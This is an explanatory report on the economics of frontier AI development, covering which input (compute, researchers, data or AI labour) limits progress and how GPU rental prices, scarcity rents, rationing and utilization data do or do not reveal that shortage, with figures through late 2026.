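# What prices and utilization reveal about the scarce input in frontier AI progress

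## What does it mean for one input to hold back AI progress?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies, called AI labs, do most of it, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their inputs are computing power (compute for short), the labour of researchers and engineers, data and, recently, AI systems that do part of the research. A lab rarely has these inputs in the proportions it wants. When one runs short, adding more of the others helps little, and economists call the short one the binding input.

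Which input limits progress also matters outside the labs. A government that restricts a lab's supply of chips will slow it a good deal if compute is the limiting input, but perhaps hardly at all if the lab has spare chips and too few researchers. Forecasts of how quickly AI might come to improve itself also depend on which input is limiting.

### The inputs

Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, above all GPUs (graphics processing units), which labs own or rent. Labs use these chips to test ideas in experiments, usually at a reduced scale, to train the models they mean to release (final training runs), and to run trained models for paying customers or their own staff (inference). These uses compete for the same chips, so a lab can have a great deal of compute in total and still too little for research.

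Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the labour into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Data includes the text, code and images a model first learns from, as well as the exercises and expert answers that labs use later in training.

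AI systems do work that people used to do, but they run on inference compute, so a lab that relies on them is turning chips into something like labour. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can find its own method for solving a loosely specified engineering problem, with humans supplying only the goal. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario for that stage, in which compute alone limits the pace.

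Money buys inputs but is not one itself, so a lab that did not reserve chips in time may have the cash and still lack them. In the spring of 2026, people at several frontier labs told the journalist Reed Albergotti that they might have spent too little on compute. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that some had underestimated demand, while others had failed to secure the power, chips or data centre leases that they now needed.

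### A lab with 100 researchers and 60,000 GPUs

Suppose every research project needs exactly one researcher and 1,000 GPUs. A lab with 100 researchers and 60,000 GPUs can staff 100 projects but equip only 60, so it runs 60. Compute is the binding constraint because another 1,000 GPUs would let the lab start a 61st project, while another researcher would add nothing without free GPUs.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. In this lab, 1,000 more GPUs have a marginal product of one project, and one more researcher has a marginal product of zero. The 40 researchers without chips are slack, meaning that the lab could lose all of them and still run 60 projects. An input's shadow price is what one more unit would be worth to the lab, whether or not the lab can buy it at that price. If the lab values a project at $10 million,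 the shadow price of 1,000 GPUs for the length of the project is $10 million. The shadow price of another researcher is zero, even if the lab pays its researchers high salaries.

As the lab acquires chips, each additional 1,000 GPUs adds a project until it has 100,000 GPUs and 100 projects. Beyond that, more GPUs add nothing, but another researcher can use the spare chips to run one more project. At exactly 100,000 GPUs, the lab needs more of both to add a project. An input's value to a lab therefore depends on what else the lab has. Here, adding chips raised the value of one more researcher from nothing to a whole project, though the researchers themselves didn't change.

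To researchers, a shortage of compute tends to look like a queue. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers how much faster progress would go if cognitive labour became abundant. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said compute was already the limit because there was a backlog of tasks to run. In the example, that backlog would be the 40 projects that have a researcher but no chips.

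This vocabulary has a longer history in the economics of poor countries. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments to target the "most binding" constraint instead of working through long lists of reforms. They gave each constraint a multiplier, the gain in welfare from relaxing it slightly, which falls to zero when the constraint does not bind. This multiplier is a shadow price. Their constraints are distortions such as taxes, while a lab's are shortages, but their warning that the most conspicuous obstacle may not be the one that matters also applies to labs. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, yet abolishing the tax may do almost nothing for growth if the country lacks worthwhile investments rather than savings.

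### Where a shortage could arise

A real lab can run short of more than two inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name five possible bottlenecks in the feedback loop where better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI: human labour, experimental compute, inference compute, data and training compute.

One model of AI production has two stages. In the research stage, people, AI systems, experimental compute and inference compute together produce better algorithms, which need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. In the building stage, those algorithms are used with training compute and data to produce a more capable model.

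Human labour could hold up the research stage if AI agents can do only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste", roughly the sense of which ideas are worth testing. Running more agents would then produce more work for the same few people to judge. Experimental compute could run short if researchers, human or artificial, have more good ideas than the lab has chips to test. A lab with too little inference compute would be unable to run enough copies of a capable model it already had. Demand for inference compute has risen very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

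The specialists the paper cites disagree about data. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets labs get more out of the data they have, in which case data need not become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only as long as the lab has enough training compute to exploit it. Beyond that point, the lab has more good ideas than it can use.

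The paper's rough calculation shows how much depends on these shortages. The loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. The economists doubt that the gain was so large, but even if it was, it comes to only about 9% per point since early 2025. They expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and to fall if one of the five inputs runs short.

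### Inputs that partly replace each other

The fixed recipe of one researcher and 1,000 GPUs is too strict. Researchers who are short of chips can design their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. A lab that is short of researchers can run many variants of an idea and keep whatever works. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. It is zero in the fixed recipe. Inputs are complements when it is below 1, so a shortage of either severely limits progress, and substitutes when it is above 1.

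Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn how much each input limits a lab is to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The table gives the answers for the example lab and for a looser model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) takes the looser model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It weights labour at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45 in software progress.

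| Change | Fixed recipe (60 projects at the start) | Looser model |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 60 projects, no gain | 46% more progress |
| Twice the compute | 100 projects, 67% more | 37% more progress |
| Twice of both | 120 projects, 100% more | 100% more progress |

Under the fixed recipe, the managers could easily identify the binding input. In the looser model, more of either input always helps, so "binding" is a matter of degree. Real labs probably fall somewhere between the two, but nobody has established where. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that labour and compute were strong substitutes in one version of their model and strong complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

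Even where one input can replace another fairly easily, a large increase in just one produces a much smaller increase in progress. If compute is held fixed, the weights in the table imply that labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace of software progress. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, guessed the same figure for Anthropic's researchers in July.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used this finding to estimate how much AI had boosted research labour. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so she reasoned that algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms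 in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two count equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, so she arrived at a very uncertain guess of a tenfold boost.

Tadepalli objects that this kind of reasoning leaves out how a lab would respond. If AI made Anthropic's researchers far more productive, each GPU for experiments became more valuable, which gave the company a strong incentive to increase research compute to match. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. His correction relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did. But the mechanism is the same as in the example lab, where the shadow price of compute rises when labour becomes plentiful.

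### Time to adjust

Which input holds a lab back also depends on how long it has to respond. Over a few days, it can do little more than move chips between uses, such as from serving customers to running experiments. Over some months, it can hire people and rent more chips. Adding new chip supply or data centres takes years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major chip factory upgrade takes about two years. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. The lab with 60,000 GPUs might therefore be short of compute this year but short of researchers two years later, once a large order of chips has arrived.

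Whether a shortage of computing power holds back progress can depend on whether we consider one lab or the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the leading labs together probably use less than half. A single lab can get more by outbidding other users, but the industry as a whole has to wait for factories to make more chips.

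Given enough time, labs can change their methods to suit the inputs they have. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs developed algorithms suited to very large training runs while compute was growing quickly. If compute stayed scarce, they might turn to methods that get more from small runs, as academic groups already do. So a shortage that seems to block progress completely over six months may limit it much less over five years.

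A project can also use only so much of an input at once, and buying more does not directly remove this limit. The example assumes that the lab can always start another project. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of agent teams, which let one project use more compute productively by coordinating many AI agents. It suggests that a lack of inputs has usually mattered more than this limit in the past, but that this could change if automation makes research inputs grow very fast.

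### Why outsiders look to markets

The labs could answer much of this from their own records, but they seldom publish what limits them. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data in 2026, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what labs spend on inference for their own research, and very few for data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see inside the labs, and gives some figures on how the company allocates its compute. Outsiders have to estimate the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*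 (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers devote to research, training and inference, and Epoch AI has had to piece together Anthropic's spending from press reports. Even complete accounts of this kind would give only quantities, which do not by themselves show what one more unit would be worth. But labs have to rent chips, hire researchers and buy data from others, and some of the prices they pay become public.

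## When does a price reveal the scarce input, and when does it mislead?

An input can be expensive without limiting a lab's progress. A lab that can buy as much of every input as it likes responds to a high price by buying less of that input, until an extra dollar is equally useful wherever the lab spends it. Prices are more informative when something prevents this adjustment.

### Why a high price alone shows little

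Suppose a researcher costs a lab $2 million a year. At $2.35 an hour, 100 GPUs rented all year cost about the same. If one more researcher would add 2 units of progress and 100 more GPUs would add 4, the lab should spend its next $2 million on GPUs. As it acquires them, each new batch adds less, because the lab ran its most promising experiments first. Another researcher adds more than before, because there are more chips to work with. Eventually both might add 3 units, and the lab then has no reason to prefer either. Economists write this condition as an equation:

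marginal product of labour ÷ wage = marginal product of compute ÷ rental price

Each side of the equation is the progress the lab gets from the last dollar it spends on that input. In the example, a researcher costs 100 times as much as a GPU and adds 100 times as much progress. If pay doubled, the lab would hire fewer people or rent more chips until the last researcher added 200 times as much as the last GPU. Researchers would then be more expensive, but a dollar spent on them would still buy as much progress as a dollar spent on chips. The lab is limited by its budget. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how readily researchers and compute replace each other assumes that labs satisfy this equation.

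The adjustment works because returns diminish. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) found that model performance shows diminishing returns to data, training steps and model size. It concludes that a firm automating a task should stop improving its model once further accuracy costs more than the labour it saves. The evidence comes from computer vision in ordinary businesses, so it supports the general logic but provides no figures for frontier labs.

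### Rental prices and income shares

Outsiders can sometimes see how much of an industry's income goes to each input, as well as what the inputs cost. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, use both to track how far AI has spread through the economy. Their two diagnostics are the change in the rental price of AI capital, by which they mean software, data and compute together, and the share of income that this capital earns. If firms minimise their costs, the two are linked:

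ln(income of AI capital ÷ income of labour) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage ÷ rental price)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour. Suppose the rental price of AI capital halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 0.5, AI capital's income falls by 29% relative to labour's, because firms rent more of it but not enough to make up for the lower price. If σ is 1.5, its relative income rises by 41%. A growing share for compute could therefore mean that compute has become more expensive and is hard to replace, or that it has become cheaper and is replacing people. To interpret the share, an observer needs to know the price and have some idea of σ.

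Bontadini and colleagues add that even a large fall in price may raise output only a little if firms use AI for tasks that were not holding production back. Capital income can also mislead, because national accounts usually record a company's payments for cloud computing as a running cost and so leave them out of its capital income. For a lab that rents many of its chips, total spending on compute is a better guide.

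### A GPU-hour worth $6 that rents for $2.35

The equal-return condition fails when a lab cannot buy as much of an input as it wants. Suppose a lab would pay $6 for another GPU-hour. The contract price is $2.35, but no GPU-hours are for sale because the cloud companies have already committed all their chips to other customers. An observer sees only the $2.35, so compute looks cheap even though it is the binding input.

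If the lab can hire freely, its last dollar spent on researchers brings in a dollar's worth of progress, while a dollar spent on compute would bring in about $2.55 (6 ÷ 2.35). The lab would move money from pay to chips if it could. The equation holds only with the shadow price of $6 in place of the contract price of $2.35. Using the contract price would underestimate how much another GPU would add.

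The $6 value applies only to the next GPU-hour. If the lab obtained 10,000 more GPUs, it would run less promising experiments on them and might value a further hour at $4. The gap between $6 and $2.35 therefore shows that the lab is short of compute now, but not how much more it would need to end the shortage.

### Signs of a real shortage

A scarcity rent is the part of a price above the cost of supplying one more unit. To find it, an observer has to estimate that cost. For a rented chip, most of it is what economists call the user cost of capital, which Bontadini and colleagues calculate for AI capital:

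user cost = purchase price × (required return + depreciation − growth in the purchase price)

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server. The owner wants a 10% return, the chip depreciates by 20% a year, and the price of an equivalent new chip is falling by 15% a year. The falling price adds to the owner's cost, so the user cost is 45% of $40,000, or $18,000 a year. That is $2.05 an hour if the owner rents the chip out all the time. Electricity, buildings and staff add 30 cents, bringing the total to $2.35. The contract price in the example therefore contains no scarcity rent, even though the lab would pay $6. If the price rose to $6, scarcity rent would make up $3.65 of it.

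The estimate is sensitive to how fast owners expect new chips to get cheaper. If they expected a 35% annual decline instead of 15%, they would need about $3.27 an hour to break even. An observer who still assumed 15% would mistake 92 cents of that ordinary cost for a scarcity rent.

Rationing is more direct evidence of scarcity than price is. If suppliers keep waiting lists or turn buyers away at the posted price, some buyers value the input at more than that price, though this doesn't show how much more. Waiting lists can also overstate demand, because customers who expect a shortage may place the same order with several suppliers.

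Unsold servers are evidence that compute is not scarce. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Brokers also told The Information that some AI startups had overcommitted (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). A company that rents out a server for $2 per GPU-hour presumably expects to get less than $2 of value per GPU-hour from using it, so its shadow price of compute is below the market price. But a frontier lab may be short of servers even while startups have spare ones, particularly if the lab needs tens of thousands of connected chips in one place.

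A premium for quick delivery shows that buyers face a shortage now and expect it to ease. If a GPU-hour costs $5 for delivery this week and $2.35 for delivery in nine months, some buyers are paying $2.65 extra to avoid the wait. A shortage that everyone expects to last would raise both prices and might leave no premium.

Looking at price and quantity together also helps. A demand curve gives the amount buyers want at each price, and a supply curve gives the amount sellers offer. Suppose that at P dollars per GPU-hour, buyers want 100 − 10P million hours a month and sellers offer 20 + 10P million. The two amounts are equal at $4, where buyers rent 60 million hours. The table shows what happens if either curve shifts by 40 million hours at every price.

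| Change | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours rented |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | 60 million |
| Demand grows | $6 | 80 million |
| Supply shrinks | $6 | 40 million |
| Supply grows | $2 | 80 million |

The price reaches $6 both when supply shrinks and when demand grows, so only the quantity distinguishes the two cases. When supply shrinks, buyers give up their least valuable uses, and the next hour is worth more only because they have fewer hours. When demand grows, buyers have 20 million more hours and still value the next one more than before. Diminishing returns would have lowered its value, so something else must have raised it, such as better ideas to test, more researchers or more paying customers.

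The test takes time to work. When sellers have no more chips to offer, higher demand at first raises only the price, and the quantity sold rises once new data centres open.

### Four ways to be misled

Sellers with market power can charge far more than their costs even when there is no shortage. With the original demand curve from the table, a single seller that could supply any amount at $2 an hour would make the most profit by charging $6 and renting out 40 million hours. The price and quantity are the same as when supply shrinks, and the $4 above cost looks like a scarcity rent. But this seller would willingly serve another customer at $6, so there would be no queue. Companies further up the supply chain can also have market power. If a chipmaker has raised the price of chips, a cloud company may earn no rent because the chipmaker has already taken it.

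Long contracts can hide a change in the market price. A lab that signed a three-year deal in 2024 may still pay the 2024 price, so an average over all contracts will lag behind what a new customer has to pay. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, an older generation, at twice the original price, so just before renewal they were paying half the new price. Similarly, customers who signed at a peak keep paying high prices after the shortage has ended.

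Demand from outside frontier research also affects prices. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, so other buyers have a large influence on its price. The labs also serve customers, so part of their own demand for chips isn't for research. According to DoNews, Nvidia attributed the higher rents to inference. If millions of new customers start using AI agents, GPU prices may rise even though the labs' research is no shorter of chips than before. Higher prices make experiments more expensive, but that doesn't show that compute is what limits them.

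Changes in quality can make a price series misleading even when every figure in it is correct. If the rent for the latest chip doubles from $2 to $4 an hour but the chip does four times as much work, the price of computing has halved. To account for this, Bontadini and colleagues divide the observed price by an index of capability. Without such an adjustment, statistics understate how quickly AI is getting cheaper. Prices for similar products can also give contradictory signals in the same week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in late November 2026, one measure of rental prices rose 4.7% for Nvidia's B200 chip and fell 5.7% for the more expensive B300.

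Even for one chip, the measured price depends on how it is collected. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised rate in mid-October was $3.53 an hour. Salaries can mislead too, since a record salary may reflect an exceptional researcher rather than a general shortage of researchers.

### Inputs without a market price

A lab also needs things that no market sells, such as safety work, and a shortage of these may leave prices unchanged. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs had to improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up. In November the company acted on this view by postponing its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast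 body of data.

Anthropic's training delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

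Market prices would have given outsiders little hint that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and related projects. These people still work for Anthropic, so the labour available for improving capabilities fell even though pay and headcount need not have changed. A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) speculated that Anthropic might use the time and compute to refine models it had already pretrained. If it did, high chip utilization would also have hidden the delay.

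Elapsed time has no market price, but we can estimate how much later a result arrives when a lab waits. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on progress. In its model, described in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so each week of waiting delays those capabilities by only a third to half of a day. In this model, starting pretraining earlier would have sped up progress very little, although it might still have affected which company released the best model first.

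Waiting delays progress much more when it slows the feedback loop between AI and AI research. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran this rule through the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, while a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The wait applies to every new model, so each one reaches researchers later. Lifland reports a smaller effect for the 14-day rule, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. All these figures are model outputs with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a one-day wait can delay progress by more than two days at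 one stage and by under two hours at another.

Permission to use compute for research could also become a scarce input. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a lab's compute that it may use to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. A lab under this cap could have plenty of chips and researchers and still be unable to run more experiments. Permission to use another 1,000 GPUs for research might be worth millions of dollars to the lab, but no one could observe that value unless governments let labs trade their allowances. GPU rents might barely change, since the lab could still use the chips to serve customers.

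New ideas rarely have a separate price. Labs pay people who might have them, and that pay reflects a guess about future ideas as well as everything else a researcher does. Once an idea is published, other labs can use it for free, however much it speeds up their work. Ways of organising research rarely have a separate price either. Bontadini and colleagues note that companies must redesign their processes to benefit from AI, and that the cost is mostly hidden in ordinary wages. A lab that lacks good ideas, or cannot coordinate its AI agents, may therefore pay high prices for chips and people even though neither limits its progress.

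### The signals compared

| Signal | What it measures | What it can show | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rental price | Payment for an hour of a chip | What more compute would cost a lab that can get it | Old contracts and changes in chip quality |
| Scarcity rent | Price above the cost of supplying another unit | Supply has not caught up with demand | Sellers' market power |
| Rationing | Unfilled demand at the posted price | Some buyers value the input above its price | Duplicate orders |
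| Premium for quick delivery | Extra payment to avoid waiting | A shortage that buyers expect to ease | A few buyers with urgent deadlines |
| Price and quantity rising together | Growth in demand | Buyers value the next unit more despite having more | Demand from outside frontier research |
| Cluster utilization | How fully chips are in use | Whether compute is slack | Busy chips may be doing work of little value |
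| Researchers' pay | Payment for particular people | How much labs value those people | Differences in ability |
| Payments for data | Payment for particular data | How much labs value that data | Differences in quality and legal rights |
| Spending shares | How a lab divides its budget | How its purchases respond to prices | The unknown elasticity of substitution |

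## What do GPU rental prices show?

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of renting an H100 for a year rose by nearly 40%, although Nvidia was already selling a much faster chip. The rise suggests compute had become scarcer. It is harder to tell how short of compute the frontier labs were, because they rent most of their chips on terms outsiders rarely see.

### Three ways to rent a chip

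Most companies that rent out GPUs are either hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) or neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in GPU rental). *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the market by contract length.

Short-term rentals last less than three months. An on-demand customer pays a posted hourly rate and can stop at any time. A spot customer usually pays less for spare capacity that the provider may take back at short notice. Providers rarely change on-demand rates. They cut them when too many chips are idle and raise them when nearly all are in use, so a posted price may stay flat for months and then jump. SemiAnalysis therefore thinks utilization is a better guide than price to demand in this part of the market.

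Contracts of three months to three years serve mainly startups and smaller labs. Buyer and seller negotiate privately, and the buyer usually pays part of the total in advance. Most large neoclouds want a commitment of at least a year.

The big AI labs dominate deals of four to five years. A single deal may cover 50 to 100 megawatts of computing capacity, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The lab can influence the cluster's design, and the neocloud can borrow against the promised income. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the compute on to a lab, because lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay.

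SemiAnalysis considers the price of one-year contracts the most sensitive measure of a shortage, because it reflects both demand from customers other than labs and overflow from the largest buyers. Suppose a lab has ordered 40,000 chips for September but needs another 5,000 in April. The price in its five-year deal is already fixed, and on-demand rates may not move for months. But if the lab seeks a one-year contract for the extra chips, it bids against everyone else seeking a contract that starts in April, which raises the price.

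In the spring of 2026, labs took some shorter contracts in this market while they waited for their large clusters. They also renewed leases on old H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), which kept those chips from returning to the market. The one-year price therefore reflects a mix of the labs' demand and everyone else's.

### From the 2023 shortage to the spring of 2026

The table's figures for one-year H100 contracts come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Every month SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 buyers and sellers what they pay or charge, and publishes the middle half of the answers as a range. Its headline prices of $1.70 and $2.35 are the midpoints of two such ranges.

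| Period | Range per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The midpoint of H100 rental prices fell by 44% between the shortage of 2023 and October 2025. Neoclouds had plenty of chips and competed on price to keep them in use. Most people in the industry expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips became widely available. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that a GPU would stay useful for six years.

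Instead, demand for the H100 held up in late 2025 and then surged. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge to AI agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rising memory prices also made servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or cancelled new clusters. Higher demand and lower supply would each raise the rental price. But customers rented most of the remaining spare chips in January and February, so the number in use must have risen at first, which a fall in supply alone would not have caused.

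By March, rationing was widespread. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies had agreed to pay more than the then-current on-demand rate for future capacity, which suggests they did not expect the shortage to pass quickly.

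The midpoint of $2.35 was still 23% lower than in the first half of 2023. The drop does not show that compute had become less scarce, because the H100 had no faster successor to compete with then. Many buyers in March 2026 also could not get chips at the going rate, so the price understates what some of them would have paid.

SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and helps labs find chips, so it benefits from interest in the market. But a competitor saw the same turning point. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the chief executive of the data company Silicon Data says that rents for all chips fell in 2025. From January 2026, neoclouds' on-demand rates for the A100 (the generation before the H100), the H100 and the B200 each rose 15–20%.

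### How the indexes are built

GPU rents have no single official price. Index makers rely on surveys, completed rentals or advertised offers.

SemiAnalysis' survey covers private contracts, which account for most of the market, but it depends on what participants choose to report. Indexes of completed rentals record what customers paid. The index that put the H100 at $2.74 in mid-October covered only neoclouds, gave larger rentals more weight and adjusted extreme values, according to EconoTimes. The index had fallen 1.8% in a week but risen 4.6% in 30 days.

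Advertised prices are the easiest to collect. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) takes the median of each provider's listings for a chip and then the median across providers, so a small company counts as much as Amazon. Listed prices vary widely. On 5 November, an H200 cost $2.09 an hour at the provider Beam and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, though the configurations differed. The index leaves out negotiated contracts, through which labs buy most of their compute.

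The way rental prices are measured can completely hide a shortage. Besides its one-year price, SemiAnalysis publishes a composite H100 index that combines its surveys with prices collected from cloud companies and gives hyperscalers extra weight. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80 while the midpoint of the one-year price rose by 38%. The composite probably missed the shortage because on-demand rates barely moved even after providers ran out of chips.

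Observers also differ on which prices move first. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) claims spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. SemiAnalysis finds that advertised prices often change only after contract prices have. The two claims are compatible, since spot prices can change daily and advertised ones often don't. But there is little evidence of a 90-day lead in the spring of 2026. One-year H100 prices were already rising in January and February, while Tunguz measures the surge in B200 spot prices from early March. These are different chips, so the comparison is only suggestive.

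### Prices in November and December 2026

The latest figures come from several indexes, so the differences between rows partly reflect how each index works. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports the figures from SemiAnalysis and Ornn, a company that compiles GPU prices.

| Chip | Measure | Date | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Advertised on-demand, from Sarı | November | $1.94 |
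| H100 | Advertised on-demand, from Sarı | November | $3.92 |
| H100 | Advertised with a commitment, from Sarı | November | $3.26 |
| H200 | Advertised on-demand, from Sarı | November | $4.61 |
| B200 | Advertised on-demand, from Sarı | November | $7.99 |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis, via Сизов | Early December | $6.62 |
| B200 | Ornn, via Сизов | Early December | $8.92 |

Over the previous three months, the B200's rental price had risen by 20% according to SemiAnalysis and by 40% according to Ornn. Tunguz reported that Ornn's figure was $2.31 in early March, so it nearly quadrupled in nine months.

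Some news reports also quote an "implied" price, which is calculated from other figures rather than observed in a rental. SemiAnalysis, for example, works out an hourly price from the terms of large deals between labs and neoclouds. If a lab agreed to pay $2 billion for 20,000 GPUs over five years, the implied price would be $2.28 per GPU-hour. EconoTimes put the B200's implied price at $9.52 in late November but explained neither the calculation nor who made it. EconoTimes later noted in *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) that this benchmark and its figures for spot and contract rentals were separate series.

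The $9.52 figure is therefore weak evidence of what anyone paid for a B200. The same benchmark put the H200 at $6.88, about 49% above Sarı's median advertised price for that chip, but put the H100 at $2.95, about 25% below its advertised median, so no simple adjustment would convert one measure into the other.

It is also unclear whether rents were still rising at the end of November. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis' review of GPU clouds, that "GPU supply has gone to zero." Two months later, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rates. The index makers Сизов quotes saw much less change. Ornn's head of markets described a small, one-time dip in on-demand rents after new US rules restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips. Silicon Data's head of research had seen no effect on demand.

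The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that Chinese customers might give up about one gigawatt of computing capacity, enough for about 480,000 GB300s at SemiAnalysis' conversion rate. He thought this was too little to cause a severe glut, though he has an interest in saying so. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a price can fall for several weeks and still be higher than it was three months earlier.

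### Comparing rent with the cost of owning a chip

High B200 rents are a sign of scarcity only if they exceed the cost of owning the chips. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investors' newsletter, puts the purchase price of a B200 at $40,000. A B200 rented out all year would bring in about $58,000 at SemiAnalysis' early December price, or $78,000 at Ornn's.

CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that cloud companies were recovering the cost of their chips in about nine months. Nine months of rent for one chip comes to about $43,000 at SemiAnalysis' price and $59,000 at Ornn's, so $40,000 to $60,000 is a reasonable range for the investment per chip, including a share of the server and network.

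The table uses the user cost formula from the previous section, with the same required return of 10% and depreciation of 20% a year. The low-cost case is the example from that section. In the last case, owners expect the price of an equivalent new chip to fall by 35% a year instead of 15%, which raises the annual cost from 45% to 65% of the investment. The shares of time rented and the running costs are also assumptions.

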